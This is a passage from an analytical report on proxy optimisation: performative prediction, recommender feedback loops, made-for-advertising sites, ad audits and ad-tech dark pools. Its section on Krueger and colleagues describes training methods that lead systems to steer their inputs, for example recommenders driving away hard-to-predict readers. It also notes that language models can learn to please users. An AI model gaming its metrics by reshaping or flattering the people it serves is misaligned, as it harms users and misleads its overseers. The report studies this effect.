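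*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) proves with an abstract example that a stable point can be the worst choice available. One can read the example as a buyer deciding how much to pay for original reporting. At pay level $\theta$, publishers supply $z = 0.75\,\theta$ units of reporting, and the buyer's payoff is $\theta z - \theta^2/2$. At a pay level of 4, supply is 3 and the payoff is 4. If the buyer treats that supply as fixed, a pay level of 3 looks better, with a payoff of 4.5. But once the buyer cuts pay to 3, supply and payoff both fall to 2.25. The buyer then cuts pay again for the same reason. Each cut looks like an improvement when judged by the latest data, but pay, supply and payoff all shrink towards the stable point at zero, where the payoff is the lowest that any pay level can give.

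This can happen even though the sensitivity, 0.75, is low enough for retraining to converge. Perdomo and colleagues proved that stable and optimal models lie close together when the data respond only weakly to the model, but Miller and colleagues show that Perdomo and colleagues' bound can be too loose to be useful to the buyer.

A field experiment suggests how a recommender can get stuck at such a point. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a short-video platform that tried to reduce late-night viewing by promoting clips of celebrities encouraging viewers to rest to a randomly chosen group of users. Late-night use in this group rose 14.75 percent during the campaign week, total use rose 2.18 percent, and engagement stayed higher for several weeks afterward.

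Luo and colleagues argue that the recommender had shown some users too little celebrity content to learn that they liked it, and that it adjusted once the campaign supplied the missing evidence. The researchers randomised the clips but not the retraining, so this explanation depends on patterns in the platform's logs. If it is right, the earlier metrics were steady partly because the system rarely varied what it showed. Engagement was higher in the new state, but so was the late-night viewing that the campaign was meant to reduce.

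### Learning and steering

A performatively optimal model avoids the buyer's mistake, but it is optimal only for the error it minimises. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference between stable and optimal models with a biased coin, and the same example works with a user's clicks. Suppose a user clicks on an item with probability 70 percent when the forecast is 50 percent. Each 10-point increase in the forecast raises the real probability by 2 points, because the feed shows the item more prominently. The stable forecast is 75 percent, which matches the real probability. The optimal forecast is about 83 percent, although the real probability is then only about 77 percent. This forecast is wrong, but its average squared error is lower (0.183 against 0.188) because it makes the user more predictable.

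*Performative Power* (2022) calls these two ways of doing well learning and steering. If $\phi$ is the model now in use and $R(\theta, D)$ is the average error of model $\theta$ on data $D$, the error after deploying $\theta$ is

$$R(\theta, D(\theta)) = \underbrace{R(\theta, D(\phi))}_{\text{learning}} + \underbrace{R(\theta, D(\theta)) - R(\theta, D(\phi))}_{\text{steering}}$$

How much a system can gain by steering depends on its performative power, the largest average change it can cause in participants' behaviour. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe an online experiment in which consistently moving the top search result down changed its traffic by as much as 66 percent. Using assumed figures for how much traffic arrives through search, they calculate that Google could influence about 30 percent of the visits to a competing shopping service. In a simple model of competition, two firms with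 interchangeable services have no performative power. A small bidder in an ad auction probably has little, but many bidders that maximise the same proxy can together change the supply.

### Scoring better by changing the users

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) asked which training methods lead a system to steer its inputs when its designers intended it only to learn from them. They use "auto-induced distributional shift" to mean any change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs. Such a change can be welcome, as when a collision alarm makes collisions rarer. It is a problem when a news recommender is scored on how well it predicts clicks, because the recommender can raise its score by driving away readers who are hard to predict. The same incentive can arise in any system trained on human feedback, including language models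 that learn to please their users.

Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden if the algorithm would not learn to act on it, even with ample capacity and training, and revealed if it would. They built two small tests to tell these cases apart. In the first, a program repeatedly predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes exactly zero in the next round, so a worse prediction now makes the next round easier.

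The second test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a program plays against its own previous choice. Its rewards are:

| Previous choice | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more than cooperating in the current round, but cooperating adds 1 to the next round's reward. The training counts only the current reward, so the program should learn to defect. Cooperation is considered a failure because it means the program has learned to give up current reward to change its environment.

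Ordinary training methods passed both tests, but failures appeared when Krueger and colleagues added an outer loop, a second layer of training that adjusts the first. They used population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. A learner that always cooperates earns 0 per round and one that always defects earns −0.5, so the outer loop can favour cooperators even though the inner training does not count future rewards. Failures were more common with larger populations and shorter intervals between replacements.

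Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from past rewards, cooperated most of the time in 10 of 30 runs without an outer loop. A program that tends to repeat itself mostly observes that cooperating after cooperating earns 0 and defecting after defecting earns −0.5, which can hide the immediate advantage of defecting. Q-learning cooperated this often only with a specially chosen starting point, without which it always learned to defect.

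The proposed remedy, context swapping, rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment. A learner that sacrifices reward to improve its environment then leaves the benefit to the next learner, so the outer loop is less likely to select it. In both tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of ordinary training, although cooperation still reached 20 percent in one setting with ten learners and very frequent replacement.

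Context swapping did not work in a simulated news service with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Each article shown at the top increased a reader's interest in similar articles, and readers who liked what they saw visited more often. Adding the outer loop made the recommender more accurate, but it also made readers' interests drift faster and further and the mix of readers change faster. Among equally accurate recommenders, those with the outer loop caused more change only above about 60 percent accuracy, which suggests that only fairly strong recommenders exploited the incentive.

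Swapping had no significant effect on these shifts when the outer loop was in use. Krueger and colleagues think swapping doesn't suit this setting because the copies drift apart, so what works for one audience may not work for the next. Swapping on a real platform would also require groups of users who don't influence one another. They describe their simulation as extremely crude. It assumes that recommendations change readers, and tests whether a training method amplifies that change.

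### Three routes to a changed population

An optimizer's data can change because existing producers adapt, because producers enter or leave, or because the optimizer steers it. The loan applicants who adjusted their credit lines are an example of adaptation, as is an established publisher that adds ad slots. A new network of AI-written sites is an example of entry, and it changes the population even if every older site stays the same. Adaptation and entry can both lower average quality, but an observer can tell them apart by following the same sites over time. If those sites stay the same while the average falls, the cause is entry or exit.

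Steering, like adaptation and entry, works by changing the people and sites in the population. The simulated news recommender changed both what readers wanted and who kept reading. Training selected the recommender's actions because of these effects, so a different training method might stop the steering. But adaptation and entry can continue even if the optimizer has no incentive to steer, as long as producers can earn money from the proxy.

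Peyronnet (2026), in *When Search Eats the Web*, models exit from the pages available to AI search engines, which answer questions from web content and may send few visitors back. Let $e$ be the share of a page's value that the engine keeps. A publisher of quality $q$, between 0 and 1, can let the engine copy its pages, or block it and live on subscriptions, licences or a direct audience:

$$\text{open: } r(1-e)\,q, \qquad \text{closed: } \omega q - \kappa$$

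Here $r$ and $\omega$ are the revenue per unit of quality from search traffic and from the alternatives, and $\kappa$ is the fixed cost of blocking. With $r = 1$, $\omega = 0.6$ and $\kappa = 0.2$, no publisher leaves until $e$ exceeds 0.6, although the alternatives pay more per unit of quality once $e$ exceeds 0.4. At $e = 0.8$, every publisher with quality above 0.5 has left. If quality was initially spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average among the remaining publishers is 0.25, down from 0.5.

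The best publishers leave first because the alternatives reward quality, while the cost of leaving is the same for everyone. In Akerlof's used-car market, by contrast, good sellers leave because buyers cannot see quality. The cost of leaving also means that the supply can look unchanged for some time while the pressure on publishers to leave grows.

Peyronnet adds that publishers who stay have less money for new material and shift to content that dates quickly. Below a further threshold, the supply of content becomes smaller and worse but remains stable. Above it, old pages lose value faster than publishers replace them, and the supply dies out. An engine that maximises the quality of its current answers can cross this threshold, while one that maximises its long-run average quality stays below it. Peyronnet assumes the shift to short-lived content instead of deriving it and leaves out gaming,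 so the model mainly describes publishers leaving.

### Publishers competing for AI answers

Publishers who stay open can rewrite their pages so that AI systems cite them more often. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of such techniques, warns that one publisher's gain can disappear once others copy the method. It recommends testing each technique several times, varying the proportion of documents rewritten from none to all.

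Dekel, Madmon and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems*, asked whether publishers ever stop rewriting their documents. In their model, each document is a point in a space where similar documents lie close together. The engine's answer is a weighted average of its own knowledge and the documents closest to the question. The engine then divides credit among publishers according to how close their documents are to the answer. A publisher earns its share of credit minus a penalty for departing from its original document. Whenever any publishers can gain by rewriting, one of them does. Because the answer depends on the documents, a rewrite can also move the answer that publishers are trying to get close to.

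Dekel and colleagues used proofs and simulations to compare three rules for dividing the credit. Winner-takes-all gives all of it to the closest document. Softmax gives every publisher a share, which falls exponentially with distance. The linear rule raises a publisher's share in proportion to how much closer its document is than its rivals' are on average. The simulations had five publishers and ran for up to 1,000 rounds, with 500 simulations for each setting.

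| Rule | Engine uses every document | Engine uses only the closest documents |
|---|---|---|
| Winner-takes-all | May have no stable outcome; rarely settled in simulations | May have no stable outcome; almost never settled |
| Softmax | Settled in all simulations, but can cycle if it favours close documents strongly enough | Can cycle; settled less often when the engine used fewer documents |
| Linear | Always settles (proved) | Can cycle; settled less often when the engine used fewer documents |

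Under winner-takes-all, a tiny improvement can win all the credit, so a losing publisher often has a reason to make one. This rule can also be unstable in the model of Ohayon and colleagues. Using only the closest documents causes a similar problem, because a small rewrite can move a document into or out of the selected set and abruptly change the answer. Engines that search the whole web typically retrieve only a few documents, so the guarantee for the linear rule doesn't cover them.

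The rules that settled were not always better for users. Winner-takes-all produced the most relevant citations, and also the most relevant answers except when the engine relied entirely on publishers' documents. Publishers did best under softmax. They did worst under winner-takes-all because they kept paying to rewrite. However, the model assumes that the engine measures relevance correctly. If publishers could make a page look relevant without making it so, constant rewriting might improve the engine's scores without improving its answers.

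## What audits of advertising spending found, 2022 to 2026

The models show how paying by a proxy could fill a market with bad supply, but purchase records are needed to show how much money that supply received. For the open web, the most detailed records come from the Association of National Advertisers, which audited its members' spending from September 2022 to January 2023 and has run a regular benchmark since early 2024. In the first audit, made-for-advertising sites received 15 percent of the money. By 2025, their share in the benchmark was about half a percent. Much of this fall seems real, but the two figures cover different advertisers and kinds of advertising.

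### Following a dollar through the logs

Every company that handles an impression keeps a log entry for it. The DSP's entry lists the site and the price, and the verification company's entry lists the results of its viewability and bot checks. For its first study, ANA had contractors match these entries for each impression so they could compare an ad's price with the results of those checks. The data covered $123 million in spending by 21 advertisers on 35.5 billion impressions.

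In 2020, a British audit could not trace 15 percent of spending between the DSPs and the SSPs. ANA used two data platforms for its matching. The first had no such gap, but the second had a gap of 17 percent, so ANA calculated fees from the first and used the second only as a cross-check. It concluded that the British auditors had lacked data, and that no money had disappeared.

Fees took 29 cents of each dollar that entered a DSP, and sellers received the other 71. ANA then subtracted the money spent on ads that nobody could have seen, ads shown to bots, ads that verification companies could not measure, and ads on MFA sites. This left 36 cents for what ANA calls true impressions. The study excluded agency fees, so the share of an advertiser's full budget that went to true impressions was lower.

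The 36-cent figure could be too low or too high. ANA acknowledges that the value of unmeasured and MFA impressions is subjective, and people may well have seen many of the unmeasured ads. Four participants had measurement for fewer than 20 percent of their impressions, and one had it for only 0.02 percent, largely because some sites and apps reject or don't support the measuring code. The figure could also be too high because it counts every ad that passes ANA's checks. Those checks are a stricter proxy than the one they replaced, but they provide little evidence of whether an ad caused a sale.

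### Where the MFA money went

Made-for-advertising (MFA) sites received 21 percent of ad impressions and 15 percent of spending. Low prices account for most of the difference, since 21 percent of impressions at a 25 percent discount would cost about 17 percent of the budget. Every advertiser bought some ads on MFA sites, but the share of each advertiser's spending that went to them ranged from 0.13 percent to 42 percent. Bots were no more common on MFA sites than elsewhere.

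The average campaign ran on 44,000 sites, with a range among participants of 3,627 to 222,534. The ANA considers using so many sites a source of waste in itself. The 3,000 largest sites supplied 86 percent of impressions. Ads on the remaining sites were 12 percent less viewable than ads on the top 500 and had twice the rate of invalid traffic.

But most MFA spending seems to have gone to relatively large sites. ANA identified MFA sites using a list of 4,500 from the vendor DeepSee. About 2,200 of these received money from the participants, and 500 of them received 98 percent of it. If impressions were proportional to spending, those 500 averaged about 0.04 percent of the study's impressions each, more than four times the average for sites ranked 501 to 3,000. An advertiser that kept only the 3,000 largest sites would therefore probably have kept most of its MFA spending.

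Spending was so concentrated in early 2023 that blocking 500 sites would have removed nearly all the MFA spending that ANA could identify. ANA still calls exclusion lists, which block named sites, futile because new sites appear every day, and it recommends inclusion lists instead. Its argument assumes that operators would replace blocked sites, which they can do cheaply.

Two large advertisers had already tried inclusion lists. In 2017, JPMorgan Chase cut the number of sites showing its ads from 400,000 a month to between 5,000 and 10,000. General Motors, whose ads had reached more than 800,000 web properties despite its exclusion lists, tested lists of 15,000 and 4,000 in 2018. Neither company's performance metrics got worse. Those metrics may not have measured whether the ads caused extra sales, but by the companies' own measures, the sites they dropped had contributed almost nothing.

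### Private marketplaces

Buyers often pay more in private marketplaces because they expect better sites. ANA grouped these deals by the number of sites in each and compared them with the open market:

| Where the ads ran | Average CPM | MFA share of impressions | Invalid traffic | Viewable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private deal, 1–10 sites | $6.03 | 0.02% | 0.2% | 67.7% |
| Private deal, 11–500 sites | $8.49 | 1.3% | 0.2% | 75.6% |
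| Private deal, over 500 sites | $5.52 | 19.8% | 1.4% | 72.1% |
| Open market | $2.75 | 26.8% | 1.1% | 78.8% |

Small private deals contained almost no MFA sites. Private deals with more than 500 sites cost twice as much as the open market and had nearly as many MFA impressions. Tom Triscari, an adviser to the study, compared these large deals to the mortgage bundles of 2008, in which good loans disguised bad ones. Akerlof expected private institutions to provide a check on quality, but that check seems to have worked here only when the list of sites was short enough for someone to know what was on it.

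Viewability was highest in the open market, where MFA sites were most common, and lowest in the smallest private deals, where such sites were almost absent. ANA took the viewability figures from a different dataset and advises using them only as a guide. Still, a buyer who ranked the four options by either viewability or price would have put the open market first.

### The fall in the benchmark

According to ANA's *Programmatic Transparency Benchmark* (2026), MFA sites received between 0.4 and 0.6 percent of participants' spending throughout 2025, and 1.1 percent in the first quarter of 2026. ANA (2026) announced the second-quarter results on August 6 but did not give an MFA share.

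Reports from the time give higher figures for early 2025. Digiday's *Ad Tech Briefing* put the median share of spending on MFA sites at 2.3 percent in the first quarter and 0.8 percent in the second, when some advertisers still spent up to 28.7 percent there. The ANA report for the third quarter gave 0.5 percent, down 0.1 percentage points, which implies 0.6 percent for the second quarter instead of 0.8. The ANA may have switched between medians and averages, or revised its data.

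ANA's figures for its main index, the share of spending that counts as effective, are also inconsistent. In November 2025, ANA reported that the share had risen to 47.1 percent from 36 percent in the first study, but in August 2026 it called 45.1 percent a record. Small changes from one quarter to the next therefore mean little, although a fall from 15 percent to about 1 percent is too large to come from rounding or a switch between averages.

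Part of the fall in the MFA share comes from a change in what ANA counts. HispanicAd reported that ANA's *2024 Programmatic Benchmark Study* (2024) added connected television, meaning ads in video streamed to a TV set. ANA treats this market as free of MFA activity, and by early 2026 it made up 47.5 percent of the benchmark's spending, compared with 42.3 percent for websites. If all the MFA money went to websites, the MFA share would be 1.1 percent of total spending but about 2.6 percent of web spending.

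The true share could be higher, because ANA subtracts MFA spending last, after fees and spending on ads that failed another test. If MFA sites had the same share of the money in those earlier deductions as they had of the rest, they would have taken roughly 6 percent of web spending, still less than half of 15 percent.

The increase in early 2026 is harder to interpret. ANA points to a growing number of MFA sites filled with AI slop, low-quality content generated in bulk. But the number of advertisers supplying data also rose from 35 to 66 that quarter. If the original 35 all stayed and kept their average of 0.4 percent, an average of 1.9 percent among the 31 newcomers would explain the whole increase.

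### What an effective impression costs

CPM counts every impression, including those nobody could see. ANA's alternative, TrueCPM, divides the same spending by the impressions that pass its tests:

$$\text{TrueCPM} = \frac{1000 \times \text{spending}}{\text{qualifying impressions}} = \frac{\text{CPM}}{\text{share of impressions that qualify}}$$

In ANA's example, site A charges a CPM of $5 but only half of its impressions qualify, so its TrueCPM is $10. Site B charges $8 and all of its impressions qualify, so its TrueCPM is $8. A buyer who looks only at CPM would choose site A.

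Each quarter, ANA ranks participants by the share of their spending that goes to qualifying impressions and compares the top half with the bottom half. The last column of the table below is calculated from the two prices.

| Quarter | Group | CPM | TrueCPM | Share of impressions that qualify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2026 | Stronger half | $5.45 | $7.46 | 73% |
| Q1 2026 | Weaker half | $7.40 | $19.04 | 39% |
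| Q2 2026 | Stronger half | $7.90 | $11.94 | 66% |
| Q2 2026 | Weaker half | $6.55 | $13.80 | 47% |

After the first quarter, ANA concluded that pursuing quality lowers prices, but in the second quarter the stronger half paid more per impression than the weaker half. The 2023 study had found no discernible correlation between price and quality for display or video ads, though it excluded groups of ads in which fewer than a quarter of impressions qualified, which could have weakened any correlation. Price is therefore not a reliable guide to the quality of a placement.

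The weaker half had the higher TrueCPM in both quarters, but that result is nearly guaranteed because ANA divides advertisers by the share of their spending that qualifies. According to ANA, the stronger half put 56.7 percent of its spending into qualifying impressions in late 2025, and the weaker half put in 37.5 percent. The gap grew from 19.2 to 21.9 points the next quarter, and ANA described the weaker advertisers as falling further behind. But the membership of each half changes every quarter, and many participants were new, so the gap could have grown without any single advertiser doing worse.

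More than half of the gap in each quarter of 2026 came from ads that the verification companies could not measure. In the second quarter, such ads accounted for 22.7 percent of the weaker half's spending and 10.4 percent of the stronger half's. Some of this difference may be measurement error. ANA found that measured viewability on identical connected-television supply can range from 0 to 100 percent, depending on how the measurement is set up. An advertiser can therefore lower its TrueCPM by moving its ads to places that accept the measuring code, even if no more people see them.

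TrueCPM also depends on the list of MFA sites. ANA's default definition of a true impression in 2023 required a human visitor and a measurable, viewable ad, but did not exclude MFA sites (ANA subtracted them separately to reach the 36 cents). Suppose an ordinary site charges $4 per thousand impressions, an MFA site charges $3, and 75 percent of each site's impressions meet this definition. Their TrueCPMs are $5.33 and $4, so the MFA site looks like the better buy. The later definition corrects this only for sites on the list.

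ANA estimated that advertisers could get about 20 percent more from their budgets by moving a quarter of their spending to the best combinations of SSP and publisher. It assumed the TrueCPM of those combinations would stay the same. That assumption probably holds for one advertiser, but if many moved at once, they would bid up prices and give publishers a reason to produce more of whatever passes the tests.

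### Whether the sites lost their market

The benchmark measures what its participants buy, and they could stop buying MFA ads without the sites shrinking. When an advertiser drops an MFA site, each page view there still sets off the same auctions, and another bidder can win them, probably at a lower price. The operator may even add ad slots to compensate. ANA also cites Jounce Media figures that measure what sites offer, and these show the MFA share of web auctions rising from about 5 percent to nearly 30 percent by mid-2023. Auction counts from after that date would be better evidence than the benchmark of whether the sites have declined.

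The participants are probably not typical advertisers. Sixty-seven companies volunteered for the first study, 44 completed the legal work, and 21 obtained their data. The other 46 dropped out because of legal and other obstacles to getting logs from their suppliers, so the study over-represents companies with good contracts or persistent staff. The ANA says its participants tend to be unusually careful to protect their brands, and expects them to have less invalid traffic than other advertisers. If the same is true of MFA sites, the 15 percent figure is too low for the market as a whole.

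The DSPs of The Trade Desk, Amazon and Yahoo also did not take part. When AdExchanger asked Bill Duggan of ANA why so few vendors had joined, he repeated the study's remark that everyone supports transparency until they are asked to be transparent. ANA obtained data from Google's DSP through the advertisers and their agencies.

Joining the benchmark probably also changes how an advertiser buys, because participants regularly receive reports on their MFA spending. In a survey of ANA members, only 8 percent of companies had tracked this spending before June 2023. A low MFA share among participants shows that advertisers who look for these sites can mostly avoid them, but it is weak evidence about advertisers who don't look.

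These figures also all depend on a vendor's judgement of which sites count as MFA. The vendor's list omits a new site until the vendor finds it, and a list of whole domains can miss a single section of a reputable one, such as the Forbes slideshow pages. Once buyers block the listed sites, operators have more reason to open unlisted ones. A falling MFA share could therefore mean that there are fewer such sites, that buyers are avoiding them, or that the vendor is missing more of them.

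ANA's worldwide totals are much weaker evidence than its logs. In June 2023, ANA applied the 15 percent share to the whole $88 billion market and estimated that $13 billion a year went to MFA sites. In December it left out connected television and lowered the estimate to about $10 billion. MediaPost's *ANA Finds Programmatic 'Waste' Has Increased 34% In Two Years* compared ANA's totals for all kinds of waste, which rose from $20 billion to $26.8 billion while MFA spending almost vanished from the benchmark. The market had grown and ANA had changed what it counted, so the two totals don't show that buying became less efficient.

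### The software or the people who set its goals

ANA puts much of the blame on advertisers, who, in its words, "prioritize cost over value". This criticism is more credible because advertisers are ANA's own members. But ANA also has an interest in its recommendation that advertisers analyse their logs, because its technology partner in the study provides that service.

The survey supports the diagnosis. Members rated brand safety (4.61 out of 5) and viewability (4.41) as the most important metrics for these campaigns, and they rated CPM above conversions, brand lift (a measure of whether ads change what people think of a brand) and return on ad spending. A bidder that found cheap, viewable, inoffensive impressions on MFA sites roughly met these priorities.

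Kroll's interviews describe why nobody stepped in. Procurement and legal staff negotiate the contracts and finance staff check the invoices, so the marketing department seldom sees either. Some advertisers avoided bringing the buying in-house because, as one source put it, they "don't want the liability" that comes with knowing more. Agencies earned bonuses for savings. The consultant who would drop the more expensive of two SSPs was manually applying the same rule as the software.

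The wide spread between advertisers also suggests that people's choices affected MFA spending. All 21 advertisers bought on the open web through a few DSPs, yet their MFA shares ranged from 0.13 to 42 percent. If only the software mattered, those shares should have been more alike. But the advertisers also differed in their audiences, formats and suppliers, and ANA did not separate the effects of these differences from the effects of the goals the advertisers set.

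The evidence on agency pay has a similar gap. It comes from interviews, mostly with intermediaries, and ANA did not test whether advertisers who pay bonuses for savings buy more MFA ads. It also did not measure the effect of agencies acting as principals, meaning they buy ad space and resell it to their clients. An agency that does this can profit directly from cheap space, regardless of its bonus.

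The bidding software can also be blamed. Before June 2023, fewer than half of the media professionals in ANA's survey had heard of MFA sites, so most of them could not have chosen such sites deliberately. The software found the sites because they scored well, and it spread each campaign over more pages than any person could check. The campaign goals did not exclude pages such as a slideshow with 200 ads. A human buyer with the same goals might have opened one and refused to pay for it, but automated buying took that person out of the process.

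Advertisers and agencies therefore seem mostly responsible for the direction of the spending, and automation for its scale. To separate their effects properly, the ANA would need to compare campaigns that used the same DSP with different goals, or the same goals with and without a person reviewing the sites.

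## What investigations of the sites themselves found

An advertiser's logs record where its money went, but not what visitors saw. Investigators therefore open the pages themselves and use the code behind each ad to identify who bought and sold it. Since 2023, they have found page designs that closely match the buyers' own metrics, and advertisers who were wrong about where their ads ran.

### Reading the code behind an ad

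An ad reaches the browser with traces of the companies that handled it. Its code usually includes the advertiser's web domain and contacts the servers of the SSP and the DSP. Scripts from verification companies show who measured the ad. The agency's name sometimes appears in a tracking string or in a "Why this ad?" panel.

Adalytics' *Are Amazon and other ad tech vendors serving ANA members’ ads* combined these clues in January 2024. Adalytics, which also investigated the Forbes slideshows, collected the ads through crawlers, web archives, manual visits and a browser extension that volunteers installed. The extension also recorded some of the prices buyers paid.

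The method makes some errors. If an agency enters the wrong link, for example, the ad counts towards the wrong brand. Investigators also can't see refunds or corrections that the companies settle later.

### Advertisers who thought they were avoiding the sites

The study grew out of work for a Fortune 500 company whose global head of media believed the brand had bought very little MFA space in the second half of 2023. Adalytics checked the company's auction purchases, private marketplaces, direct deals, social media and retail media (ads that retailers such as Amazon sell using their shopping data). It found that more than $10 million had gone to MFA sites, which could be a large or small share of such a company's budget. The broad search may partly explain the surprise, because an advertiser that checks only its auction purchases would miss ads that reached MFA sites through a retailer or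 a social network.

For the wider study, Adalytics chose 22 sites that fitted the trade bodies' definition, bought visitors through Taboola or Outbrain (companies that place "recommended" links under news articles), showed more than 1,000 ads to one visitor in a short session, and were classed as MFA by DeepSee or Jounce Media. Thousands of brands had ads there. The advertisers included the US Federal Trade Commission and 16 of the 17 companies that ANA had named as participants in its first study. The SSP Magnite handled ads for 11,671 brands on these sites, and Google's buying tools handled ads for 7,272.

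These numbers show only whether a brand's ads appeared, not how much it spent, and Adalytics says its findings can't be used to rank vendors or estimate spending. The findings are compatible with the steep fall in ANA's benchmark, since a brand that had cut its MFA spending by 99 percent could still appear on some of the worst sites. The ad loads aren't typical, because Adalytics selected sites that showed visitors more than 1,000 ads.

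The sample is better suited to testing vendors' promises, because a single exception can show that a promise was broken. In June 2023 the SSP Sharethrough said it would use Jounce Media's list to remove MFA sites from its standard private deals and from custom deals created after July 1. Adalytics found ads for Dell, Microsoft and Comcast that appeared to reach sites on that list through Sharethrough's private deals. This may not have been a breach, because the promise didn't cover older custom deals. Some DSPs also let buyers turn off MFA filters, so an ad on an MFA site doesn't prove that a DSP's filter failed.

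Adalytics saw no ads from the DSP of The Trade Desk, which had a policy of not buying from MFA sites. This suggests that bidding software can avoid well-known MFA sites when its owner decides it should, though Adalytics warns against drawing wider conclusions from 22 sites.

Other buyers seem to have been overconfident too. *The MFA Report 2024* (Broughton, 2024) surveyed 100 media professionals in the US and UK, who rated their confidence in the transparency of their programmatic buying at 4.1 out of 5. Their estimates of the share of their ads that ran on MFA sites averaged 15.3 percent and went as high as 55 percent. The average is so close to ANA's published 15 percent that some respondents may have repeated it instead of checking their own data. Among buyers with high MFA exposure, 52 percent said they analysed their own logs, which would not help much if they were looking for low prices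 and high viewability.

### A tactic for each measure

Investigators' descriptions of these pages match the buyers' measures closely:

| What the buyer checks | What the page does |
|---|---|
| Number of impressions | Reloads ads every few seconds and splits articles into slides |
| Viewability | Keeps "sticky" ads fixed on the screen while the reader scrolls, and shows several ads at once |
| Completed videos | Starts muted videos automatically |
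| Attributed sales | Shows each visitor the same ad many times |
| The look of the page | Shows few or no ads to people who type in the address |

Reloading produced the most extreme numbers. One person received 2,117 ads for H&R Block, a US tax-preparation firm, on a single article in less than an hour, or at least one every 1.7 seconds on average. Adalytics also calculated what advertisers paid per person reached instead of per impression, and found that the supermarket chain Kroger paid $5.49 to reach one visitor, or $5,491 per thousand people.

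Advertisers can set a frequency cap, which limits how often one person sees an ad. An engineer who has built DSPs told Adalytics that caps fail on these sites because a large DSP spreads its bidding over thousands of servers, and a bid from one server takes a couple of seconds to register on the others. A page that sends out thousands of requests at once can therefore collect many bids before the count is updated. This explains a short burst better than a session that lasts many minutes. For the longer sessions, it seems more likely that the advertiser set no cap, or that the DSP didn't match requests from the same visitor when they arrived through dozens of SSPs.

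Broughton says some sites show several ads at once to raise viewability, often away from the reader's line of sight so that they don't distract from the content. He cites data from Lumen, a company that measures attention, in which as many as 70 percent of technically viewable ads got no attention. Lumen was a partner in the report and benefits if buyers replace viewability with attention.

The video tactic also works on networks that claim to screen their sites. Adalytics found YouTube ads for the travel companies Vrbo and Agoda playing automatically and without sound on MFA sites. The ads reached those sites through Google's network of video partners, which Google describes as carefully vetted.

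Attributed sales are harder to inflate, but a page full of ads can do it. A media executive at a Fortune 500 company told Adalytics that many DSPs credit an ad with any purchase in the following 14 days or more, which is longer than most households go between trips to buy groceries. A food brand that shows its ad to enough people will therefore get credit for purchases they would have made anyway. This is compatible with Jounce Media's estimate that ads on MFA sites are much less likely to receive credit for a sale, because that estimate is per ad, and a thousand ads shown to one shopper may share the credit for a single purchase.

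### Pages that change for inspectors

An article on Globetip, one of the 22 sites, showed five ad slots to a visitor who clicked an Outbrain ad, but no visible ads when an investigator typed in its address. The difference seems to depend on the tracking text that an ad network adds to a link, which identifies the visitor as coming from a paid ad.

Some of the sites also told Google and Bing not to list their most crowded articles. Two large publishers, Reference and Investing, applied this instruction to articles on one subdomain but not to ordinary content on their main sites.

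Each practice has a possible explanation other than deceiving buyers, though the effect on an inspector is the same either way. A publisher has to recover the cost of a bought visitor at once, while a visitor who typed in the address cost nothing and may come back if the page is pleasant. Hiding the crowded pages from search engines may protect the rest of the site. Rijo reports that after Google changed its ranking in 2011, specialists warned that layouts which push content below the ads could hurt a site's position.

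A snapshot from one month also can't show that operators invented these tactics in response to a particular metric. That inference is based on how well the tactics fit the metric. For example, a silent video that nobody chose to play has little value to a reader or a brand, and makes most sense on a page that earns money from completed plays.

### Accounts that pool unrelated sites

The ANA recommends inclusion lists, but these work only if the buyer knows which site is selling the impression. The industry introduced two public files to help buyers identify the site. In ads.txt, a publisher lists the seller accounts that may sell its space and marks each as direct (the publisher controls the account) or a reseller's. In sellers.json, an SSP lists the account holders it pays.

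Papadogiannakis, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *The Devil is in the Details*, tested how far these files can be trusted. They looked for ads.txt files on almost 7 million websites in February 2023 and found them on 456,971. The files listed 591,546 different accounts as direct, and 185,535 of these appeared on more than one site. Sharing an account is normal when one company owns all the sites. The researchers use the term "dark pool" for a set of sites that share a direct account but have different owners.

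A dark pool could direct money to a site that advertisers avoid. Suppose a bookshop's site has passed an SSP's review, and the bookshop lets a fake-news site use its account number for a fee. The revenue from both sites then goes into one account, and the fake-news site can also send bid requests that name the bookshop as the source. An advertiser that has blocked the fake-news site may still pay it.

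Papadogiannakis and colleagues found almost 15,000 dark pools. Of the pools with at least one site from a list of misinformation outlets, 59.6 percent were dark, as were 82 percent of those with a piracy site. They regard the total as a lower limit because privacy rules hid most site owners, and only 3,981 sites had a known owner. However, some of the pools they counted may not be dark, since two companies with different registered names may belong to the same group.

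Many of the largest pools seem to come from careless or self-interested labelling by intermediaries. One account was listed as direct on 42,412 sites, although it belonged to the ad company 33Across. Tens of thousands of site owners are unlikely to have arranged this among themselves. The researchers concluded that some resellers give clients their own account numbers and have them mark the accounts as direct. They also identified 30 resellers that had registered as publishers with other ad companies, which can attract buyers who prefer to deal directly with publishers.

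Pools with a misinformation site had a median of 336.5 members, compared with 4 for all pools. Papadogiannakis and colleagues take this as a sign that objectionable sites cluster in large pools. But a large pool is more likely to contain any given kind of site, so the gap would exist even if misinformation sites joined pools at random. A large pool is also more likely to contain two sites with known, different owners, which raises the dark share. A fairer test would compare misinformation sites with ordinary sites of similar popularity.

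The files don't record payments either. The researchers mapped possible routes for revenue and used outside estimates of what the sites earn, but an ad may reach a site by a different route. A site also earns nothing from copying an account number unless the account's owner cooperates. The study therefore shows that the labels are unreliable, but not how much money passes through the pools.

### What it costs to fill the pages

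In March 2026 the verification company DoubleVerify gave details of AutoBait, its name for the AI-written network of more than 200 sites mentioned earlier. The operators had left their content-generation system exposed in the sites' code, including their instructions to the AI models. Nagornov, Geles and Bader (2026) published the instructions in *DV Exclusive*.

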